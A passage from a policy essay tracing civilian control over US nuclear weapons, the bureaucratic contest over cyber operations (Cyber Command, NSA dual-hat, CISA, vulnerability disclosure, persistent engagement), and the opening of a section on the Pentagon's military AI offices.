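This may have been partly bravado, and it does not show that LeMay had ordered his crews to act without the president. But by then the Strategic Air Command had its own bombs, so civilian custody would not have prevented them from doing so. The exchange also shows that the committee and LeMay were planning for different wars. Sprague asked whether the bombers could survive a first strike, while LeMay expected to strike first.

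Striking first was probably a poor plan as well as an unauthorised one. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, so the Soviet Union could still do terrible damage in return. According to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018), Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and some of their own officers wanted to be able to strike first, though the senior minister Alexei Kosygin opposed this. A false alarm is much more dangerous when each side expects the other to strike first.

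### The first joint war plan

By the late 1950s the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commanders all had nuclear weapons and often planned to hit the same targets. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former head of the Air Force, proposed a single target list and a single plan. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) reproduces many of the documents from the dispute that followed. SIOP stands for Single Integrated Operational Plan, and 62 refers to the 1962 budget year.

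The Air Force wanted the Strategic Air Command to write the plan, partly because it had powerful computers. Burke, for the Navy, wanted the Joint Chiefs to keep direct control, because they would find it very difficult to review a list that another organisation had drawn up.

Eisenhower listened to both sides for two hours on 11 August 1960. When he considered trying the new arrangement for a limited period, Twining objected that "the Navy would sabotage it". Eisenhower dismissed the accusation but gave the work to a joint staff at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters. General Thomas Power, who had succeeded LeMay as head of the command, also directed the joint staff. That October a Navy inquiry found that the command used its computers for less than 5% of its targeting work.

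Nye describes the result as a plan for a 2,164-megaton strike. Burr's figures, also from Kaplan, show that this was the yield of the alert force only, the bombers and missiles that could launch at short notice. The whole force would have delivered more than three and a half times as much.

| | Alert force, in retaliation | Whole force, striking first |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | More than 3,200 |
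| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Total yield | 2,164 megatons | 7,847 megatons |
| Soviet and Chinese dead, as Kaplan reports | 175 million | 285 million |

The Joint Chiefs' estimate in June 1961 was lower. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports 108 million dead in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China from an attack by the whole force. (The percentage given with the Soviet figure, 54% of a population of 217 million, would make it about 117 million.) Another 2.6 million would have died in Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defence sites. The planners left out fire, so the true toll could have been much higher.

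The plan attacked China along with the Soviet Union because the planners treated the two as one "Sino-Soviet bloc". The head of the Marine Corps complained that the plan made no distinction between communist countries at war with the United States and those that were not. China had no nuclear weapons in 1960, and its alliance with the Soviet Union was already breaking down.

Much of the excess came from technical requirements that a president was unlikely to examine. The official guidance called for at least 75% assurance that the weapons needed for each target would arrive. According to Unredacted, the staff appears to have sought as much as 97% assurance of destroying the first 200 targets. If each bomber had an even chance of getting through and destroying its target, 75% assurance would take two bombers and 97% would take five. The planners also required so much damage that they would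 have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated.

Civilians had formal authority over nuclear planning throughout. In November 1958, after seeing a study that assigned a weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, Eisenhower said he did not want "100 per cent pulverization" and asked for alternatives. But in February 1960 he accepted Twining's recommendation to attack military, government and industrial targets together, and then insisted on a simultaneous first blow. His science adviser, Kistiakowsky, did not give him the briefing that frightened him until November, when the war plan was nearly finished. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks to review the plan.

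The next administration found the plan hard to change. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that the plan appalled Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in January 1961. According to the Nautilus Institute, planners separated the strikes on China from those on the Soviet Union in the 1961–62 revision. The revised plan gave the president more options, but each was still enormous, and one insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr dates fundamental change to the late 1970s, after two more administrations had pressed for it.

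### Authority granted in advance

If only the president can order a nuclear attack, an enemy might prevent any reply by killing the president or cutting communications with the commanders. Eisenhower's answer was predelegation, which is permission given in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions. He first approved it in 1956, for air defence, and by the end of 1959 he had extended it to several senior commanders. They could use nuclear weapons against an attacker if there was no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him.

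*Cyber Analogies* (Goldman and Arquilla, 2014) describes predelegation, which gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, as an inexpensive way to handle the always/never dilemma when civilians must also stay in control. It keeps the weapons available, but makes unintended use more likely and weakens civilian control. The president has to decide how far down the chain of command the permission should go, whether anyone can withdraw it during a crisis, and how much to tell the enemy. Permission that the enemy doesn't know about may make retaliation more certain, but it cannot deter an attack.

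Eisenhower kept his instructions secret. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a major Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force. Withdrawing them would have restored the weakness they were meant to remedy, but keeping them meant relying heavily on each commander's judgment of what counted as an attack, and LeMay had already shown that a commander could differ widely from the president on that question.

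Commanders in a cyber conflict may have even less time, and the same question of advance authority has arisen there.

### Coded locks

The locks dealt with a different danger, that someone with access to a weapon might use it without permission. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies to use in wartime. American law required the weapons to remain in American custody, but custody could mean very little in practice. In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later described seeing German fighter-bombers loaded with American atomic bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle.

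Agnew went to the engineers at Sandia, who were working on a coded switch that would keep a bomb from arming until someone entered the right numbers. It became known as a permissive action link. The Joint Committee pressed the new administration to adopt it, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported it as protection against unauthorised use during a crisis. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those meant for American units.

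Many officers disliked the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons. They feared that a lock might jam or a code might arrive too late, leaving a crew with a useless weapon under attack. This concern was reasonable, and it was the same readiness argument that the services had used to win custody of the weapons. Some officers also suspected that locks in Europe would lead to locks everywhere. The Strategic Air Command's weapons got coded controls much later than those in Europe. The Navy's submarine missiles went without them, partly because a submarine might be unable to receive a code, and relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together.

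Installing a lock did not guarantee that the operators would use it as civilians intended. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, said that into the 1970s the Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to a row of zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, civilian officials wrongly believed for years that the codes guarded against unauthorized launches.

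A lock could stop a sentry, a rogue pilot or an allied unit that seized a bomb, but it would not stop a senior commander who had both the code and advance permission to use the weapon. Together, locks and predelegation moved control away from crews and left more of it with top commanders.

The locks still gave civilians a form of control that custody had failed to provide. The Commission had given up most of its bombs, but its laboratories continued to design weapons, so it could build a restriction into them. A lock works even if no civilian is beside the bomb and civilians do not know the war plan.

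### From overseer to promoter

The Commission was also losing its independence in a field it knew well. Until 1954 the government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, and made the Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety.

Scholars say an overseer has been captured when it comes to serve the industry or programme it oversees. Nye says that powerful commercial interests captured both the Commission and the Joint Committee, which became more interested in promoting nuclear power than in regulating it. He adds that the lobby for nuclear energy at home and abroad helped provide India with materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion, and justified France's sale of sensitive plants to Pakistan and Germany's to Brazil.

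The record supports much of this, but the pressure did not come only from companies. Miller's *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* describes Eisenhower pushing for nuclear power with a zeal that surprised his advisers, including the commissioners. The Commission worried about "grandiose" public hopes for the technology but went along under pressure from the president, and the first American nuclear power plant was finished in 1957. An agency that promotes an industry because the law and the president require it is not yet captured, but it risks capture as its budget and reputation come to depend on the industry's success.

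In an early example, the Commission's own safety advisers said in 1956 that there was not enough evidence that the Enrico Fermi reactor could operate safely at its planned site near Detroit. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the public was not harmed. In 1971 a federal appeals court told the Commission that its narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

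The Joint Committee had unusual power over the same programme. It could write legislation, which joint committees normally cannot, and the Commission had to keep it informed about secret work that most members of Congress never saw. Other members therefore tended to defer to it. This made it a strong overseer when its members were suspicious, as they were about the bombs in Europe. But many of them wanted nuclear power to succeed, and few others in Congress knew enough to challenge them.

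A civilian owner can therefore lose control by knowing too little about the people it oversees or by coming to share their aims. The Commission had legal possession of the bombs but knew too little about how the armed forces would use them, and its custody became a formality. It knew the nuclear industry well, worked with it daily, and came to share its aims. Closer contact with the operators would reduce ignorance but can also lead to capture. Civilian experts inside the Strategic Air Command might have exposed the problems in the war plan sooner, but if they had spent their careers there, they could easily have adopted its assumptions. The State Department's use of the Air Force's blast figures in 1957 suggests that civilians can adopt military assumptions even at a distance.

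The reforms of the 1970s dealt mainly with capture. Nye dates the end of both bodies to late in the Ford administration, which is too late for the Commission and slightly too early for the committee. Ford signed the law abolishing the Commission in October 1974, two months after taking office, and it closed in January 1975. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing. Research, promotion and the building of warheads went to a separate agency, and then to the Department of Energy, created by a 1977 law. According to *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), that law brought most federal energy programmes into one department for the first time.

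The Joint Committee lost its power over legislation in the House in January 1977, Ford's last month in office. Congress formally abolished it later that year, under Carter, and divided its work among several committees. This broke up nuclear power's group of champions in Congress, but it also left no single group of members who followed both the reactors and the bombs.

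## Intelligence, military and civilian agencies in the contest over cyber operations

At any given time, an atomic bomb was in the custody of either the Atomic Energy Commission or the armed forces. Cyber operations are harder to divide among agencies, because several can have a good use for the same break-in to a foreign computer network, and one agency's use can ruin another's.

### One intrusion, four agencies

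Suppose American hackers have broken into a server that a foreign army uses. The NSA wants to keep collecting intelligence from it, while a military commander wants to shut it down before a battle. Homeland Security officials care most about the software flaw that let the hackers in, because American hospitals and power companies may run the same software. State Department diplomats may worry that the server is in a friendly country, or that the intrusion breaks a rule the United States wants other governments to follow.

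In 2008 the American military shut down a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to attract and identify extremists, the Washington Post reported two years later. Military officers had concluded that extremists were using the site to plan attacks on troops in Iraq. The CIA objected that closing it would destroy a valuable source. When the military's network-warfare unit took the site down, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

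A simple calculation shows what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose an intrusion yields intelligence worth v each month, and in any month there is a chance q that it stops working because the other side finds it. The intelligence it can be expected to yield in total is:

v / q

If access to a network has a 5% chance of being lost each month, it can be expected to yield 20 months of intelligence. An attack usually reveals the intrusion, so it makes sense only if its result is worth more than that intelligence. An intelligence agency and a military command could accept this rule and still disagree, because the agency has a good idea of what the intelligence is worth, the command has a good idea of what the attack would achieve, and neither has much practice estimating the other's figure.

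### Three shocks at the Pentagon

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an unannounced exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a team of NSA hackers played a hostile country and attacked the Pentagon's networks with publicly available tools. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber warfare, that the team needed only four of the 14 days the organisers had allowed for the attack. Few of the defenders noticed anything. When John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, asked who was in charge of protecting the networks, nobody could tell him.

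In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of military and other computers in an episode investigators named Solar Sunrise. The intruders were two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had coached them, though some officials had suspected Iraq. They had used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system for which a patch already existed.

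Senior officials learned from these events that somebody had to be in charge, and by the end of 1998 they had created a Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense. Applying the other lesson, that units should install software patches promptly, depended on thousands of administrators who had not been in Hamre's meetings. The task force later took on attack as well as defence, but in 2004 and 2005 the Pentagon separated the two again, putting the head of its communications agency in charge of defence and the director of the NSA in charge of attack.

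The third shock came in October 2008, when NSA analysts noticed a malicious program signalling from inside the Pentagon's classified networks. It had apparently spread from a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. Officials had thought these networks were safe because they had no direct connection to the public internet. The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took more than a year. William Lynn, who became deputy defense secretary in 2009, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

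During the clean-up, officials disagreed about what kind of event it was. According to the Washington Post, the military's offensive unit proposed attacking the program on computers outside the Pentagon's networks, including some in other countries. Senior officials refused because the program looked like espionage and did not justify such an aggressive response. Afterwards the Pentagon banned flash drives, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates concluded that the people who attacked networks and those who defended them should be under one commander.

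These events support only part of Nye's point that organisations learn in lumps. Government reports had warned about computer vulnerabilities since 1991 without prompting the kind of reorganisation that followed each shock. But the order for a single command came twelve years and two more shocks after Hamre's question, and by then the services had started to compete for the job.

### The Air Force's bid and the dual-hat

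The Air Force moved first, adding cyberspace to its mission statement in December 2005. In November 2006 its secretary, Michael Wynne, announced plans for an Air Force Cyber Command. The service opened a provisional headquarters in Louisiana in 2007 and advertised its new role on television. Politicians from several states lobbied to host the permanent headquarters. The other services had their own network units and saw no reason to accept the Air Force as the leader.

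The Air Force's bid to lead in cyber operations failed partly because it had neglected its nuclear mission. In June 2008 Gates dismissed Wynne and the Air Force's chief of staff over the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons and parts, including the six cruise missiles that crews had flown to Louisiana by mistake. In August, weeks before the new cyber command was due to start work, the Air Force suspended it. That October its leaders put the cyber units into a smaller organisation and decided to create a major command for nuclear forces instead.

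In June 2009 Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which drew its people from all the services. It began work in May 2010 at Fort Meade in Maryland, beside the NSA, and General Keith Alexander led both, an arrangement known as the dual-hat. Lawyers can treat the same act by the same hacker as intelligence or as a military operation, and the choice determines which congressional committees oversee it. The dual-hat gave one officer both kinds of authority. According to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, the government intended it as a temporary way for the command to use the NSA's staff, equipment and expertise while it matured.

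Supporters say the dual-hat is the quickest way to settle disputes like the one over the Saudi website, because one person hears both sides and can decide. Critics object that the officer is then judging disputes between two organisations he runs. The arrangement also weakens civilian oversight. As rivals, the Air Force and the Navy each had a reason to tell civilians about weaknesses in the other's plans, but two organisations with the same chief have much less reason to take a dispute to the defense secretary.

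Presidents and Congress have repeatedly considered ending the "dual-hat" arrangement, under which one officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents recommended ending it. Obama kept it then, but by the end of 2016 he favoured a split. Congress, however, barred any split until Cyber Command had its own command systems and the tools to operate alone. Pentagon officials revived the idea without success in the last weeks of the first Trump administration.

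The dual-hat arrangement survives, but it means that a single dismissal can leave both the NSA and Cyber Command without a confirmed head. This happened in April 2025, when President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, and it lasted until the Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd in March 2026. Rudd told senators that the dual-hat was "a very effective construct" and promised to keep reviewing it. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) reports that he answers to both the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

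In September 2026 Rudd began to reorganise the NSA into five centres, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The purpose, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), is to get the agency's intelligence to the battlefield faster. One would expect this from an officer who spent decades in special forces and also runs a combatant command, but the NSA's other customers will not necessarily lose out. The agency's last comparable reorganisation, about ten years earlier, tried to merge its offensive and defensive staff. Many current and former officials regard it as a failure, which fits poorly with the lesson that Gates drew from 2008.

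### A separate cyber force

Cyber Command still depends on the five armed services for most of its people. *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (2026), an opinion article by Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery in Military Times, argues that each service puts its own core mission first. Skilled hackers therefore have to move into management to be promoted, and the services struggle to keep them. The Navy has neglected sea transport and the Air Force air transport in a similar way. The services compete for prestigious commands, but they gain little from training hackers for Cyber Command.

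In June 2026 a commission from two Washington research organisations, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published a plan for a cyber force of about 30,000 people. According to MeriTalk's *Commission Says Standalone Cyber Force Could Launch Within 12 to 18 Months*, the new service would recruit, train and certify people, and Cyber Command would keep planning and conducting operations.

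The commission put the initial budget for a new cyber service at $10 billion to $11 billion, most of it money the Pentagon already spends. Task & Purpose's *Officers only* gives the two main components as about $7.7 billion requested for cyberspace operations in fiscal 2027 and $2.8 billion for the services' cyber personnel. The existing services would therefore lose people and money, so opposition is unsurprising, although opponents say they object because a new service would add bureaucracy and confusion.

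The commission also weighed where to put the force. Placing it inside the Department of the Army would be faster and cheaper, but Military Times' *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (2026) notes the risk that the Army would treat it as a low priority, which is the complaint the force is meant to address. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Army option in an amendment to the annual defense bill, but the amendment narrowly failed in committee that June (Novelly, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*, 2026).

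The Pentagon's own programme, Cybercom 2.0, announced in November 2025, gives operators specialised careers without creating a new service. Pentagon officials have conceded that the usual model, in which services supply people to commands, has not met cyber's needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybercom 2.0*. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, said in June 2026 that the programme was a foundation for any future cyber force, not an alternative to it. MeriTalk's *Sutton* also reports that the National Academies were still studying the question, as Congress had ordered.

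The Senate committee's bill would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, making a more senior civilian responsible for the subject. The bill has not become law. A Senate vote to begin debate on it failed in July, 50 to 46, and after the November elections Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described its future as uncertain.

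### The civilian side

The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for protecting civilian government networks, but the NSA had most of the experts. In March 2009 Rod Beckstrom, who ran the department's National Cybersecurity Center, resigned. In his resignation letter, he complained that the NSA effectively controlled the department's cyber work through the staff it lent and the technology it supplied, and that his centre had received only five weeks of funding in a year. He also argued that letting one organisation handle all the government's network security and monitoring was dangerous for democracy.

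Homeland Security was legally responsible for networks that it could not protect without another agency's staff, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had been for its bombs. The NSA's help was valuable, but an agency that also breaks into networks may sometimes prefer to leave a flaw unfixed, and people who value their privacy may not want a spy agency monitoring their government's computers.

In November 2018 Congress strengthened the civilian side by establishing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the Department of Homeland Security. CISA protects federal civilian networks and helps companies and local governments protect theirs. It relies heavily on cooperation because most of these systems belong to others. In November 2020 President Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after the agency contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in that year's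 presidential election.

CISA has fared much worse than the military side since January 2025. It lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in a few months (Geller 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Trump officials argued for a smaller agency partly because they believed its work on misinformation amounted to censorship. The administration then partly changed course. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA has waived its hiring limits and added more than 200 people, and that it expects more than 400 others. But the fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut $385 million and about 867 positions.

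CISA has also lacked a confirmed director since January 2025. Senators blocked one nominee, reportedly over a cancelled Coast Guard shipbuilding contract. At a hearing on 19 November 2026, the next nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, would not say whether CISA needed more money until he had studied its gaps, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts*. For comparison, Cyber Command's budget request for a single AI programme rose from $5 million to $138 million in one year (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

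Congress created another civilian post in 2021, the national cyber director, who advises the president and is supposed to coordinate the agencies. In November 2026 Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director. MeriTalk could not establish whether she would keep her Pentagon job (*Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*). If she does, she will work for one of the departments she is supposed to coordinate.

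### Permission to attack

Agencies also compete over who must agree before an operation goes ahead. Obama's directive of October 2012, which Snowden later leaked, required the president's specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. Other departments could raise objections as a proposal moved up through committees of the National Security Council. The directive made an exception for emergency defensive action.

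Its defenders could point to cases in which the military did not know or consider what other agencies knew. In 2016 Cyber Command prepared to delete the Islamic State's propaganda from servers around the world, some of them in allied countries. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department wanted to warn those countries first, because they feared losing the countries' cooperation on intelligence and policing. Pentagon officials thought a warning could expose the operation. The dispute went to the White House and lasted weeks, and the government eventually notified some of the countries.

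Cyber Command saw this as an argument for changing the rules. In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with a classified order that lets the president delegate defined authority to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Other agencies are still consulted, but it is harder for one of them to stall a proposal. John Bolton, then national security adviser, said that the government's hands were no longer tied. The Biden administration reviewed the order and by most accounts kept its main features.

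To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose each agency, judging independently, approves 80% of good operations and half of bad ones.

| | Six agencies must all agree | One department decides |
|---|---|---|
| A good operation goes ahead | 26% | 80% |
| A bad operation goes ahead | 2% | 50% |

Requiring all six agencies to agree guards against mistakes, because any one of them can catch a bad plan, though in practice the protection is weaker because the agencies do not judge independently. The requirement also means lost opportunities, which are justified when a bad operation could do great harm but not when the operation is small and reversible. A sensible policy would sort operations by their likely consequences, and both presidents' rules did so to some extent. They differed mainly over which operations should require agreement and who should decide.

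The usual argument for delegation is speed. Nye contrasts the 30 minutes a president might have had to react to a missile attack with the 300 milliseconds a computer might have between detecting hostile software and disarming it. Officials cannot confer in that time, so the response must be automatic and they must write the rules beforehand. Nye also asked when such active defence becomes retaliation or attack, and the head of Cyber Command had testified that the legal rules were not fully settled.

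In a chapter of *Cyber Analogies*, Peter Feaver and the cyber specialist Kenneth Geers compare advance permission for cyber operations with Eisenhower's nuclear predelegation. In both cases, the speed and surprise of an attack favour authorising commanders in advance to respond. But a commander whose base had suffered a nuclear attack would know it had happened and could probably guess who was responsible, while a commander whose network fails may not know whether it was attacked or by whom. In Solar Sunrise, a quick counterattack would have hit Iraq, the leading suspect, for intrusions carried out by teenagers.

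The 300-millisecond figure is a strong reason to let software block an intrusion on the defender's own network, where a mistake is usually easy to undo. But it does little to support quick attacks on other people's networks, because gaining access to them generally takes weeks or months of preparation. Officials can consult the State Department in that time, even if they would prefer not to.

In August 2026 Trump issued a memorandum allowing vetted private companies to break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups under government direction. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). They may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use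 of force under international law. Companies must post at least $1 million, which they can lose if they break their contracts.

The memorandum gives offensive work to two civilian departments, one of which also contains CISA. Officials must still check that operations do not conflict with those of other agencies, which include the State, Treasury, War and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. This consultation is about as broad as the kind the Pentagon was freed from in 2018. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Leonard Bailey doubts that the programme will attract the companies it needs, because executives of firms large enough to matter are unlikely to accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks.

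### Keeping or disclosing a software flaw

When US government hackers find a software flaw that its maker does not know about, the government can report it so the maker can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret for its own use. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which officials drew up in 2010. The White House published the rules in November 2017.

1. The agency that has found the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and the secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
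2. Any agency with an interest says within five business days whether it agrees with the proposal to disclose or keep the flaw.
3. If agencies disagree, their experts try to reach a settlement. Failing that, a board of about ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary, and a losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the government keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it, normally every year.

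The board is supposed to weigh the danger to American users, the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and the effects on companies and foreign relations. These criteria cover the interests of all four agencies in the earlier example. The process has a large gap, because the government may buy a hacking tool on terms that forbid it to disclose how the tool works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it did not know enough about the flaw to submit it for review.

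The public has very little evidence about the results of these reviews. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure leaves out how long the agency used them first and how serious the rest were. Congress later required annual reports, and the first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had chosen to keep in earlier years. Those ten are a good sign that reconsidering earlier decisions has some effect. But nobody outside the government can calculate a disclosure rate, because the number of flaws it kept is secret.

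The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends heavily on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 secret flaws put the chance at 5.7% a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20% from a much larger set of flaws in widely used software. Over five years, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is 25% at RAND's rate and 56% at the lower end of the other estimate. An agency that accepts RAND's figure will keep many more flaws than one that accepts the higher estimate. Both estimates predate AI systems that can find and exploit flaws at machine speed, which 35 business associations described in a November 2026 letter to Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If outsiders now find flaws faster, agencies have less reason to keep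 them secret.

A software flaw that an agency keeps secret for its own use can also leak. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after it feared that the tool it had built to exploit the flaw had been stolen. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The victims had not installed the repair, the same mistake that had let in the teenagers of Solar Sunrise.

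### Persistent engagement

By 2018 Cyber Command had concluded from a decade of intrusions that the nuclear approach, threatening retaliation and waiting, had not prevented them. Its officers had watched Chinese hackers steal commercial and military secrets and Russian hackers interfere in the 2016 election, always stopping short of anything that would justify war. The political scientists Richard Harknett, who had worked at the command as a visiting scholar, and Michael Fischerkeller argued that the nuclear approach could never prevent such intrusions, because opponents in connected networks are always in contact and whoever keeps taking the initiative gains an advantage that adds up over time.

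U.S. Cyber Command called its strategy persistent engagement. Its teams would operate continuously against adversaries, working in foreign networks before an attack reached the United States. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, it cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had run fake American social media accounts. It also sends teams to search for intruders in the networks of countries that invite them, which it did 22 times in 17 countries in 2023.

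The doctrine suited the command, since it called for more operations, more people and the looser authority that the command gained the same year. The command also had direct experience of adversaries, which the State Department lacked. Diplomats had been negotiating rules for cyberspace at the United Nations, but officers who saw intrusions every day had reason to doubt that the rules were working.

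Jason Healey, who had helped to found the 1998 task force, made the main case against persistent engagement in 2019. The theory assumes that adversaries who meet constant resistance will eventually restrain themselves. Healey argued that they may instead see American hackers in their networks as aggression and respond in kind, and that each side will then treat the other's response as proof that it was right. He did not claim that this was certain, but objected that Cyber Command had no agreed way to tell which was happening.

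Most of the evidence on escalation is reassuring. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely escalated. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes, Cyber Command attacked Iranian computers, and the crisis subsided. But nearly all of the cases Valeriano and Jensen studied come from a period when the United States was more restrained, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when it conducts cyber operations constantly.

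The same research offers less support for the claim that cyber operations change an opponent's behaviour. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness found that only about one in twenty produced a concession. The effects of individual operations are often brief. The Islamic State moved much of its propaganda to other servers after 2016. Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers, in the autumn of 2020, but the network's operators were soon working again. That December a private security company discovered that Russian spies had been inside the networks of several federal departments for months, after getting in through an update to SolarWinds software.

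Supporters of persistent engagement can fairly answer criticism over SolarWinds by saying that guarding civilian networks is not Cyber Command's job and that nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. They can add that the doctrine was meant to produce a gradual advantage, not concessions. But these arguments make the doctrine hard to refute. The Strategic Air Command's claim that its procedures had prevented nuclear war was hard to refute in a similar way.

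Rudd told Congress in April 2026 that the command had run roughly 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, according to War on the Rocks' *Cyber Operators Are Deployed in Place*. The number of missions measures effort. Estimating their effect would require comparing how often adversaries got in, how long they stayed and how hard it was for them to return, before and after the command began to oppose them. Most of those records are classified, and no such comparison was public in September 2026. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials were then previewing a new strategy that puts still more emphasis on offensive operations.

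## Who controls military AI in the United States and China

Cyber Command has kept much the same form since 2010, but the Pentagon has reorganised its AI work every few years. Each new office had a broader role than the last, while the armed services kept most of the money and nearly all the users.

### The Pentagon's AI offices

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to bring AI into military use quickly. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, so the team bought software that could identify vehicles and people in the footage. Maven had about $70 million for its first year, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran it under the Pentagon's senior intelligence official. Having one task and one group of users helped it move fast, but it had no authority over how the rest of the department used AI.

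According to CSET, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, told the Pentagon that it struggled to adopt innovations, not to produce them. In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI to every service, with Shanahan as its first director. The services had to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year with the centre, but they kept their own budgets and could largely make their own decisions. In the defense act for 2021, Congress put the centre under the deputy secretary of defense and let its director sign contracts worth up to $75 million a year.

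AI software also needs data, and the services kept theirs in incompatible databases. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, ordered the AI centre to merge with the Pentagon's data officials and a team of software engineers. The new Chief Digital and AI Office opened in February 2022. It took over Advana, a database system that the Pentagon's comptroller had started in 2019 to prepare for a financial audit and that officials had begun using for many other purposes. Most of Maven went instead to the intelligence agency that analyses satellite images.

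| | Started | Reported to | Money | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | April 2017 | Under secretary for intelligence | About $70 million in its first year | Buy and field software for analysing drone video |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | June 2018 | Chief information officer, then the deputy secretary from 2021 | About $90 million in 2019 and $240 million in 2020 | Coordinate larger AI projects; from 2021, sign some contracts itself |
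| Chief Digital and AI Office | February 2022 | Deputy secretary, then the under secretary for research and engineering from August 2025 | A share of the $1.8 billion the whole Pentagon sought for AI in 2025 | Set data and AI policy; from January 2026, order other offices to hand over data |

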